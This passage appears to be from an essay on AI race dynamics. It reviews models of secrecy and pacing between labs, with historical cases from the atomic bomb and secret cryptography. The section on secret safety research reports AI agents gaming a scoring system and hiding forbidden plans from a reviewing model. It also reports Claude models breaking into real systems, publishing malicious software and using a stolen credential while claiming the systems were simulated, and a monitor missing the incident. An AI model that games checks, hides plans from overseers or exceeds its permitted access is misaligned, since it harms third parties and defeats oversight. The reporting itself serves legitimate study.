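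Public information becomes the most dangerous case only when a fairly small lead almost decides the race. With μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, this happens above about m = 6. At m = 6, a country that drops half its precautions while an equally capable rival keeps all of its own raises its chance of winning from 50% to 95%.

The crossover at 6 could be quite different with other settings. With the same μ and enmity, Armstrong's formulas give almost exactly the same risk for private and public information, about 49% each, so these settings are close to a borderline even without luck.

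According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, decisiveness is probably low when researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when a new technology refines an existing one. Either description could apply to AI. If larger training runs keep producing predictably better models, a lead in chips may be close to decisive. If AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet, a smaller team could still win.

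They also considered accidents caused by the loser. In their extended model, overall safety is a weighted average of both countries' safety levels, with at least half the weight on the winner's. This seems closer to the situation of AI companies, since a company losing the race could still have an accident with an unreleased model.

Giving the loser more weight makes the race more dangerous under all three assumptions about information. Each country gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. The loser also tends to be the weaker and less careful country. If enmity is below 1, some weak countries become more careful because their choices matter even when they lose, but this does not offset the added risk. When e = 1 and μ = 2, dividing the weight equally raises the no-information risk from zero to 50%.

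### How far to trust the models

In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager tentatively conclude that public knowledge of capabilities seems beneficial in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. They also warn readers not to change their minds too much because of any one model, including their own, and suggest checking a model's assumptions against real races.

They point out that leading AI labs were publishing their capabilities and still investing heavily in safety, which one would not expect from Armstrong's model. This may have been luck, or the labs may have thought that the end of the race was far off or that customers would avoid a careless company. The labs have since become more secretive, so their earlier behaviour may be a poor guide to how they would act near the end of a race.

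Several other assumptions are questionable. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat what the countries know as fixed from the start, although real competitors can spy, bluff or choose what to reveal. They also assume that decisiveness stays the same throughout the race and that both countries know its value. Both models describe a single choice, whereas real developers can react to one another. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) makes this point about Armstrong's model, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead lets firms see one another's internal progress after a delay.

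The models also assume that competitors give up when they can't profitably win, which real people may not do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs, each acting as a company. In every round, a safe choice moved a player one step forward, and an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The player who was ahead at the end won a large prize, but the more often they had chosen the unsafe option, the more likely they were to lose everything. The players could see each other's choices and progress.

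Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often. The evidence for this is weak, because Fernández Domingos and Han found the tendency in an exploratory analysis after the data did not support their planned hypotheses, and it was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. A more reliable pattern was that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option just after their opponent had.

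If companies behave like this, a company that is behind could become less careful after learning how far behind it is, or that a rival is taking less care. But the experiment had no secret version to compare with the open one. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in the models a disaster hurts everyone.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between countries, suggests that a laggard's behaviour depends on how hostile the competitors are. When they are only moderately hostile, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

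### The German atomic bomb

During the Second World War, the Allies thought they were racing Germany to build an atomic bomb. They had good reason to worry, because scientists in Germany had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, was working there. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014), many believed Germany might be as much as two years ahead. Without evidence to the contrary, they assumed its best scientists were working on a bomb with the full support of German industry.

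Fear of a German atomic bomb was at its worst in the middle of 1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who led the atomic research in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence about German progress. He also wanted to speed up the American project, which the warning could help him do, though he seems to have believed it.

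Around the same time, Germany was deciding not to make a bomb a priority. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* says the Germans thought by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research, mainly on reactors, but never built anything like the Manhattan Project's factories.

*What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) explains that the project's secrecy was mainly meant to keep Germany from learning about the Allied work, but it also made it harder for the Americans to find out about Germany's. Military intelligence was told nothing about atomic energy, so its officers couldn't have recognised signs of German progress. In autumn 1943 the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, suggested that the project run its own intelligence operation, which became the Alsos mission.

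Alsos was a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies through Europe. In Italy, two physicists told the team that a German bomb would take at least ten years. In Paris in 1944, the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie said the Germans had made little progress, though some of his questioners did not fully trust him.

Big Think describes the capture of Strasbourg that November as the mission's first big intelligence break. German physicists had worked at the university there, and HistoryNet reports that the mission's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, found a large collection of their papers. He concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time.

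In the spring of 1945, the team captured Heisenberg and several colleagues, and seized about 1,100 tons of uranium ore near Stassfurt. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told Marshall that finding the ore seemed to remove any possibility of a German atomic attack. The Allies later held ten German scientists in an English country house and secretly recorded their conversations. News of the bombing of Hiroshima astonished them.

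### Why the work continued

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. Groves agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but he wouldn't consider the question settled while any evidence might point the other way. A lack of evidence couldn't prove that there was no bomb, and the consequences of being wrong would have been terrible. The doubt also suited Groves because he wanted to finish the project.

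The bomb had other possible uses by then. The United States was still fighting Japan, and in June 1943 Vannevar Bush, a senior science official, had talked with President Roosevelt about using the bomb there. The Soviet Union was becoming a concern too. In March 1945, at Groves's request, 612 American bombers destroyed a plant near Berlin to keep Soviet forces from capturing it. The first atomic test took place that July, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was the only scientist there who left when it became clear there was no race with Germany.

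The early part of this history fits the private-information case fairly well. The Allies knew roughly how their own work was going but not how Germany's was, and the fear of being behind made them work faster. If they had known clearly how the German project was going at the end of 1942, they would have had less reason to hurry.

The later part of the Manhattan Project is harder to interpret. In the models, a team that discovers it is far ahead takes more precautions but still finishes the technology, so the fact that work continued is not evidence against the models. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who wrote that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was apparent that Germany would lose. If he was right, knowing about the lead did not make the project as careful as the models would suggest. One explanation is that teams in the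 models hurry only to finish before the other teams, while by 1945 the Americans had other reasons to hurry.

Groves's doubts point to another weakness in the models, which assume that public information is always true and that everyone believes it. He had a good British assessment more than a year before the war in Europe ended and still wanted more proof. Competitors might also doubt a company that said it was behind them, especially if it would benefit from their slowing down.

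German openness could have reassured the Allies, but Allied openness might have alarmed the Germans, who had given the bomb a low priority partly because they doubted that anyone else could build one soon. Evidence of the American effort might have changed their minds, although Germany would still have struggled to find the money and materials.

A similar thing happened with long-range missiles in 1957, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, exaggerated how many his country was making. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that by 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, the US had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the US had more than 1,000.

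The German case shows that fear of a hidden rival can speed up a dangerous project even when the rival is barely trying, and that the project can continue after the fear has gone. It can't show how often this happens, or whether an open race between the Allies and Germany would have been safer. It also differs from competition between AI companies, because the two sides were at war and each had reason to think the other would use the bomb against it.

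## Whether rivals can hold back when they cannot see each other's work

Several leaders of AI companies said in 2026 that they would like to go more slowly if their competitors did too. *Racing to Ruin* quotes an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if he knew every competitor would join. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

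In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. *Pacing* means deliberately holding the growth of AI capabilities to a speed that safety work can match. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the signatories urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools pacing would require. Amodei argued in a September essay that slower development would give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon voiced their support.

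Some critics warned that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that the Trump administration opposes AI regulation partly because it fears losing ground to competitors. They also quote an August essay by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

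By December 2026 these calls had not led to any public agreement to develop AI more slowly. The news agency ANI reported in September that Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The White House safety accord set no limit on the pace of development, and METR estimated in November that Anthropic itself had sped up. A company might go at full speed until a joint slowdown was agreed, whether it sincerely wanted one or only wanted its rivals to slow down.

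Even after signing an agreement, each company would wonder whether the others were continuing in private. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm. If it became necessary, they would want governments to set thresholds for dangerous levels of research automation, and to encourage companies that crossed one to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. This kind of pacing would be especially hard to check, because a company that only pretended to comply could keep running the same chips in the same buildings.

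### A model of pacing with hidden progress

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would hold back without a government forcing them to. Unlike the one-shot race models, theirs lets each firm change its speed at any time and respond to what it sees the other do.

Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a complete pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk unless the more capable firm is above the threshold, in which case a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits arrives at a rate of λ per unit of time. Pacing means that both firms develop at speed g and stay exactly on the threshold.

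A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at a rate of exp(αA − βB), where α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. Firms value later profits less, discounting them at rate r.

In the version with hidden progress, a firm keeps a new model internal for a lag, L, before deploying it. Until then, the rival can't see the model, and the model neither earns money nor creates risk. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can therefore race for a time L before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but it never closes the gap of (1 − g)L.

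The following table shows when pacing can last if λ is the same at every point above the threshold.

| Disaster rate, λ | Can the firms sustain pacing? |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | No, whatever the lag |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) up to (1 − g)α | Only if the lag is no longer than a maximum, L* |
| (1 − g)α or higher | Yes, whatever the lag |

The two boundaries come from comparing extra growth with extra danger. If both firms switch from pacing to racing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the disaster rate is lower than this, both firms would rather race than pace, even if they could see each other's work.

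If only one firm switches, its profits grow faster by (1 − g)α, which is more than if both switch because its rival advances more slowly. When the disaster rate is at least (1 − g)α, racing alone isn't worthwhile even for a firm that is never caught. When the rate is between the gain from racing together and the gain from racing alone, a firm would like to race alone but not alongside its rival. Whether it cheats then depends on how long it can race alone.

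Racing is also a possible equilibrium in all three cases, at any lag. If each firm expects the other to race, both may race even if pacing would leave them better off. High risk makes a pacing agreement possible, but the firms still have to reach one.

### The middle case in numbers

Suppose α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.8. The two boundaries are then 0.5 and 1.0, so this is the middle case.

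If both firms pace, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. Discounted at a rate of 3, each firm's future profits are worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 for every unit of profit it earns at the start. If both race openly, profits grow at a rate of 1, but the firms also face the disaster rate of 0.8. Racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.8) = 0.357, so both firms are better off if both pace.

A firm that cheats does better than 0.357, because for a while its rival is still pacing. During that time the cheat's profits grow at a rate of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. After subtracting this growth from the discount and disaster rates, its profits count for less at a rate of 3 − 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3. After the rival notices, both race, and the rate becomes 2.8. Adding up the two periods gives the value of cheating, B(L):

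B(L) = 1/2.3 − (1/2.3 − 1/2.8) × exp(−2.3L)

| Lag, L | Value of cheating | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.357 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.373 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.386 | 0.40 |
| 0.35 | 0.400 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.410 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.427 | 0.40 |

The maximum lag, L*, is about 0.35 time units. With a longer lag, each firm would break the agreement as soon as it began, expecting to profit even though it would be found out. At L*, a firm that cheats gains a permanent lead of about 0.17 units of capability, which earns it about 19% more profit in the race that follows than it would earn against an equal.

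L* depends heavily on the disaster rate, λ, and on the speed of safety work. It falls to 0.09 if λ is 0.6 and rises to 0.61 if λ is 0.9. With λ at 0.8, slower safety work (a safety threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.5) cuts L* to 0.15, while faster work (a threshold of 0.6) removes the limit. Faster safety research reduces what firms give up by pacing, so they can tolerate more secrecy.

The time units are arbitrary, so L* has no fixed length in months or years. If one unit were a year, L* would be about four months, but the firms would value a dollar of profit a year away at only five cents, and racing for a year would carry a 55% chance of disaster. If one unit were ten years, L* would be about three and a half years, the discount rate would be 30% a year, and the risk of disaster from racing would be about 8% a year. Kokotajlo guesses that internal models are three to nine months ahead. Depending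 on the unit, that lead could be too long for pacing or well within the limit.

Pacing also has to start in time. In the version of the model without a lag, two equally capable firms that have already passed the threshold can pause until safety work catches up, but the danger and the discounting continue while they wait. With the same numbers, pausing is worth less than racing once the firms are more than about 0.05 units above the threshold, a point they would reach by racing for about a tenth of a time unit.

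A firm usually can't get the benefits of pacing by slowing down alone. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, risk grows as capability rises further above the threshold, and the leader slows down while its rival races throughout. The leader's future profits are then worth 0.3396 for each unit of current profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. The difference is small, but a firm that cared only about profit would still race.

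### Limits of the model

The most doubtful assumption is that a model creates no risk until its owner deploys it. As METR has argued, a model can be dangerous while it is still inside the company. Firms that recognised this danger would find cheating less attractive, since they would face the risk before earning the profit. But a cheating firm's rival and the public would also face a danger they couldn't see.

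The assumption of a fixed lag also favors pacing. In the model, hidden progress always becomes visible after exactly L, when the firm deploys it. A real company could keep its best model for internal research indefinitely, and a rival watching its releases might never learn about the cheating. Rivals in the model also interpret what they see correctly. A real company could mistake a rival's lucky research result for a broken promise and start a race that neither wanted.

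Both firms in the model also know the disaster rate and the position of the safety threshold. Nobody can measure either for AI, and companies disagree about how dangerous their work is. With the numbers above, a firm that believed the disaster rate was 0.4 would prefer to race however much it could see of its rival's work, and could agree to pace only to gain an advantage. Companies might settle their disagreement about the danger by being open about safety findings, but not by being open about capabilities.

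The model may make pacing look harder than it is, because its firms lose only their own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everybody else. On the other hand, the model has only two firms, which may make pacing look easier than it is. An agreement between two American companies would not bind a third American company or a Chinese one.

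AI systems that help with research might also undermine pacing. Suppose they doubled the firms' top speed from 1 to 2 and left everything else in the example unchanged. Open racing would be worth 1/(3 − 2 + 0.8) = 0.556, compared with 0.40 from pacing, so the firms would race at any lag. The danger would probably also increase if capabilities moved ahead of safety so quickly, but pacing would become possible again only if the disaster rate rose to at least 1.5 or safety work sped up.

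Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, perhaps through an evaluator placed inside the company. This shortens the lag without requiring anyone to release a model early. But it helps only in the middle case, and nobody knows whether AI companies are in it.

### How quickly firms learn that a rival has stopped

In *Racing to Ruin*, published two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh studied a more drastic decision, in which each firm chooses when to stop racing for good. The risk comes from advancing the technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped. The firms continue to earn money from what they have already built.

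If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a definite limit. The limit is the point where the danger of going further outweighs the gain, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too, so neither goes past that point. Competition may still lead them to go further than a firm with no serious competitor would.

With slower news, a firm that stops has to wait for its rival to find out, while its profits shrink as the rival pulls ahead and the danger continues. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In the paper's main example, this happens when the delay averages more than 15 time units. With a shorter delay, both firms always stop eventually. They stop despite such slow news because the race is so deadly, with a disaster rate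 of 1 per time unit. When the news is fast, the firms go past the limit by an amount at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

Faster news can also make things worse if the firms don't trust each other. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be irrational and never stop. Two rational firms might stop together on an agreed date, or one might stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster news helps the firm that goes first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But a firm also has more reason to ignore the agreed date and wait for proof that its rival has stopped, since waiting now does less harm, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

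In the same example, suppose each firm gives its rival only an 8% chance of being rational.

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What two rational firms may do |
|---|---|
| 2.3 to 4 time units | Either stop together at once or race forever |
| 0.56 to 2.3 time units | Always race forever |
| Less than 0.56 time units | Stop, or still race forever with a limited probability |

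Even with instant news, two rational firms that trusted each other this little could have up to a 30% chance of racing forever. If each thought the other had a 50% chance of being rational, they would avoid the trap in the middle row. Their chance of racing forever would then be at most about 19% with an average news delay of 4 time units, and at most about 0.2% with instant news.

AI companies may not distrust each other enough for faster news to backfire in this way. If some do, a common stopping date with moderately good monitoring could work less well than having one company go first.

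These results depend on the assumption that stopping is permanent. Real companies can start again, and Fudenberg and Koh say that threats to resume could prolong a race or help end it earlier. The results also depend on the source of the danger. If crossing a dangerous threshold left a permanent risk of disaster, stopping would not remove that risk. Firms already facing a high background risk would have less future profit to protect, and so less reason to stop.

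### How people behave in races

In both models, firms calculate exactly what is best for them. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han provides some evidence about how people actually respond to a rival. Pairs of players raced by choosing safe or unsafe steps. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The maximum risk of losing everything was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

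Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the groups with maximum risks of 60% and 90%, though they had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was higher. Players' general attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions, players copied their opponents quite strongly. When two players were level and one had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised that player's odds of choosing unsafe next by 84% to 90%, depending on the analysis. This would raise an even chance of choosing unsafe to about 65%.

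The weaker effect of falling behind also depended on the players' last moves. After both had played safe, each step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of choosing unsafe by 26% in the one analysis that found a significant effect. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect of a lead was slight and in the opposite direction. People who started with an unsafe move also tended to choose unsafe more often later.

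The agreement in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* depends on this kind of copying. Each firm paces as long as it sees its rival pacing, and races if it sees the rival race. Real people seem to do something similar without instructions, though not every time, so visible restraint could spread in the same way as visible carelessness. But the experiment had no hidden moves, so it doesn't show what players would have assumed about one.

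Simulation games provide weaker but richer evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and technology companies competing to build transformative AI. The sessions ran from September 2020 to July 2024, well before the recent calls for pacing. An independent interviewer asked the three lead facilitators what they remembered from almost 200 hours of play.

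Secrecy and deception were common. Companies emphasised safety when talking to governments but frequently gave it a low priority internally. Players sometimes agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, but they had trouble trusting one another. Governments usually had to impose cooperation, for example by nationalising companies or partnering with them. When the players divided into national blocs, the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

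Rivals often learned about each other's work through theft of model weights or research secrets, which was among the most common events and was unlikely to build trust. The facilitators also thought that good outcomes nearly always required coordination between competitors, so they did not regard coordination as hopeless.

These observations are a poor guide to how often real companies would cheat. The facilitators were recalling games that some of them had helped design, and the game was about a race from the beginning. Play also lasted only a few hours, and players had no reputation or money at stake, which could make lying more attractive to them than to a real executive. The results are more useful as a list of ways an agreement could fail.

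### Whether racing breeds secrecy

Secrecy could be a result of racing as well as a cause. A company in a close race has more to lose if a competitor copies its methods, so it has a stronger reason to hide them. Its rivals then know less about its work, which may make them more suspicious and more inclined to hurry.

Rendall and colleagues say that an AI race would probably promote secrecy and make public debate about the risks harder. They cite other researchers for this but offer no measurements. They also think that a race would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and that AI is unusually easy to misjudge because outsiders can't count it as they count planes or missiles. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was behind the other.

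Some historical evidence supports the claim. Fist and colleagues point out that OpenAI published detailed information about GPT-3's design, training and data in 2020, and that Google published detailed research in 2022 on how a model's abilities depend on its size, data and computing power. AI companies now disclose very little of this kind. Google DeepMind's reported restrictions on publishing fit this pattern.

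Companies became more secretive as competition grew, but that doesn't prove competition caused the secrecy. Their models also became more valuable and more dangerous in the wrong hands, and either change could make a company more secretive even without a close rival. A better test would compare companies under different amounts of competitive pressure at the same time, but nobody seems to have done this.

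Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy between countries has not reached the level of the nuclear arms race. They add that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Chinese companies publish the weights of strong models, which would be odd if China were trying to hide everything it had. China might also have a secret programme, but the published models are not evidence of one.

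In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, nobody chooses the lag. If firms could, those that meant to keep an agreement would want a short lag so that rivals could see them keeping it, while those that planned to cheat would want a long one. Refusing inspection could therefore make rivals suspicious, but it would be weak evidence of cheating because honest firms also have trade secrets to protect. Refusal could be harder to excuse if firms could show an evaluator an AI model's capabilities without revealing its methods.

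### Whether rivals are already going as fast as they can

One possible objection is that rivals are already racing as hard as they can, so what they know about each other makes little difference. If a company is using every chip it can buy and every good researcher it can hire, news of a competitor's progress can't make it go faster.

If this is true, a company could no longer defend secrecy by arguing that revealing a new capability would frighten its rivals into speeding up. It could still object that disclosure would help them copy its methods, which was the concern behind McCandlish's remark about handing out a roadmap.

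Fist and colleagues think this concern is manageable. They argue that most or all frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand the industry's general technical trends, so publishing those trends is unlikely to change who is ahead. They would make an exception for some new breakthroughs, especially ones that foreign companies don't know about. They also think the public interest in knowing how far a particular company has automated its research outweighs the company's commercial concerns. That argument would cover some of the kind of information Anthropic withheld from METR's public report. However, they recommend that companies share such information voluntarily rather than under a legal requirement.

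But the objection is probably too strong. A company that can't buy more chips today can still move some from safety tests to training, or skip a test that would delay a release. Over time, a rival's success could persuade investors to pay for more chips. A company working at full capacity can also become more careless, as closely matched teams do in the one-shot models.

The objection fits governments even less well. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on exporting advanced chips, including to China, which is hard to reconcile with a determined race between the two countries. They worry that China could start racing if it became convinced that the United States already was. A government that is not yet racing could still speed up a great deal, so its beliefs about foreign projects would matter more than those of a company already moving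 almost as fast as it can.

Being able to see each other's work would matter to companies that wanted to slow down, even if they were already going at full speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a racing firm is already going as fast as it can, so better information can't make it go faster. But better information could make the firm willing to slow down, provided that the danger is great enough and the rival is willing too.

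## Whether a solution to AI safety would be found in secret and shared

A good enough safety solution would help even rivals who could not agree to slow down, if they all used it. A group working in secret would have to find a method and confirm that it works, then get it into the most capable systems and decide whether to tell anyone else.

### How few people it takes to find a method

Some alignment research now needs very few people. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten known faults in small language models. The faults included deception, unsupported claims, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

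Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public tests. The agents could see one another's scores and code before trying again, but could not see the test questions or train the small model to imitate a stronger one.

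A method's score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed. For example, a method that trained a model to behave honestly 85% of the time, up from 40%, would have closed 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve behaviour on just one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

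The agents improved the small models' behaviour on all ten faults, including on tests the agents had not been told about. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly still worked when tested with Petri, a tool that simulates difficult conversations to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, to spend up to eight hours each devising methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the humans worked on. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

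The cost matters more for secrecy, because a small private group could afford it and nobody outside would notice the work. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the rental of some chips. In this case, Anthropic published the study and released the code for running the agents.

The study covered only faults that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that agents would have no way to measure progress on faults that are new or too rare for anyone to have written a test. Other faults might appear only after a model has worked for days, which would make trying hundreds of fixes impractical. The agents also cheated in 39 of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. A few tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI model that reviewed their proposals. A monitoring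 model caught these attempts, but a secret group would have fewer people to notice any that the monitor missed.

### Knowing that it works

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct all ten faults in an early copy of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable commercial model. The copy had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, gave the early copy an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

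Only Anthropic could supply that early copy. An outside group with a promising method would have to either ask a frontier developer for something similar, which would end its complete secrecy, or test the method on models anyone can download and hope the results carry over to more capable ones.

Even a frontier developer can misjudge its own models. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises that were connected to the internet by mistake. It said at the time that the models had apparently believed their targets were simulated. After a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed.

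In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous.

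Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. One of the company's newer monitors would have missed the incident too, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic has since added tests for this kind of situation, but it thinks other gaps probably remain.

Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing alone. If a model passes all of 10,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that did a million tasks a day would fail about 300 of them. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real work, which a scheming model would not do.

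Outside testers can think of situations that the developer missed, and they have less reason to hope that the method works. They may be able to test it without publishing it. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the incidents with wide access to records and permission for staff to share confidential information. A secret group could make a similar arrangement, but it would need evaluators with access to the most capable systems, and a handful of evaluators would still find fewer problems than researchers everywhere could.

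### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

Cryptographers have kept protective discoveries secret before. Clifford Cocks's secret work on encryption at the British agency GCHQ began with an idea from his colleague James Ellis. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that distributing secret keys was a problem for the armed forces, but everyone thought secure communication was impossible without them. He changed his mind after reading a wartime report about a telephone system in which the recipient added noise to the line and then subtracted it. By 1970 he had proved that encryption without a shared secret was possible in principle, but he didn't know enough number theory to find a practical method.

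Cocks found a method in 1973. The recipient chooses two prime numbers, keeps them secret and sends out only their product. For a small example, suppose the primes are 5 and 7, so the product is 35. To send the message 2, the sender raises 2 to the 35th power, divides by 35 and sends the remainder, which is 18.

The recipient uses the two primes to decrypt the message. Dividing 18⁵ by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, and dividing 18³ by 5 also leaves 2. The only number below 35 that leaves both remainders is 2, the original message. An eavesdropper would first have to split the product into its two primes, which is easy for 35 but extremely hard for a product hundreds of digits long.

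Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, devised a second method in 1974 and a simpler version later. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published almost the same method in 1976. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* says they did not know about the British work. *Clifford Cocks, James, Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, from the NSA (GCHQ's American counterpart), confirms that GCHQ stayed silent until 1997. Academics had published a close relative of Cocks's method 20 years earlier. The NSA credits the 1973 method to Ellis, but Ellis himself credits Cocks. Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery independently, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

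GCHQ gained little from being first. Cocks says in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that the agency considered using his method but correctly decided it was too expensive at the time. Schneier (1998) argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ never understood what it had. Soldiers already had a chain of command for distributing keys and seldom needed to exchange secrets with strangers, but businesses and private individuals did. The agency also missed digital signatures, which let someone prove that a message came from them.

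This is good evidence that a few people can make an important discovery and keep it hidden for decades. The public benefited during that time only because outsiders rediscovered it. Ellis explains that cryptographers normally disclose such secrets only when there is clearly nothing more to gain from keeping them.

A safety solution would be harder to confirm than the arithmetic in Cocks's method, which his colleagues could check on paper. But they could not prove that nobody would ever find a fast way to factor large numbers into primes. People trust the method's security mainly because mathematicians have searched publicly for such a way for decades without finding one. Confidence in a safety solution would probably have to come from similar attempts to break it.

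Encryption could protect British messages even if no other country used it, but an alignment method used by only one company would not protect the public from another company's misaligned system.

### A cipher with an unexplained design

IBM's work on the Data Encryption Standard (DES) suggests that people can benefit from knowledge while it is still secret. In 1973 the American government asked for a cipher that businesses and civilian agencies could use. NIST's history *Data Encryption Standard* says officials asked the NSA to help evaluate the candidates. IBM's entry became the national standard in 1977.

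In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), Coppersmith disclosed that he and his IBM colleagues had known since 1974 about an attack called differential cryptanalysis. Academics did not publish it until around 1990.

The attacker obtains encrypted copies of many pairs of messages, where the two messages in each pair differ in a chosen way. The secret key affects both messages equally, so it cancels out when the attacker compares them at the start of a round of scrambling. The attacker can then guess how the difference changes over the cipher's 16 rounds and work back to the key.

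The IBM team defended against this by choosing lookup tables for the cipher in which no input difference led to any particular output difference more than a quarter of the time. A pattern that had to pass through ten tables would therefore hold at most about once in a million attempts. The attack that Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published on the full cipher needed about 160 trillion chosen messages, which made it impractical.

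IBM published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design. After talking with the NSA, the team decided that explaining the design would reveal an attack that worked on many other ciphers and deprive the United States of an advantage in codebreaking. Some outsiders suspected that IBM or the NSA had hidden a trapdoor in the tables. Coppersmith wrote his paper partly to show that the secret design criteria had strengthened the cipher.

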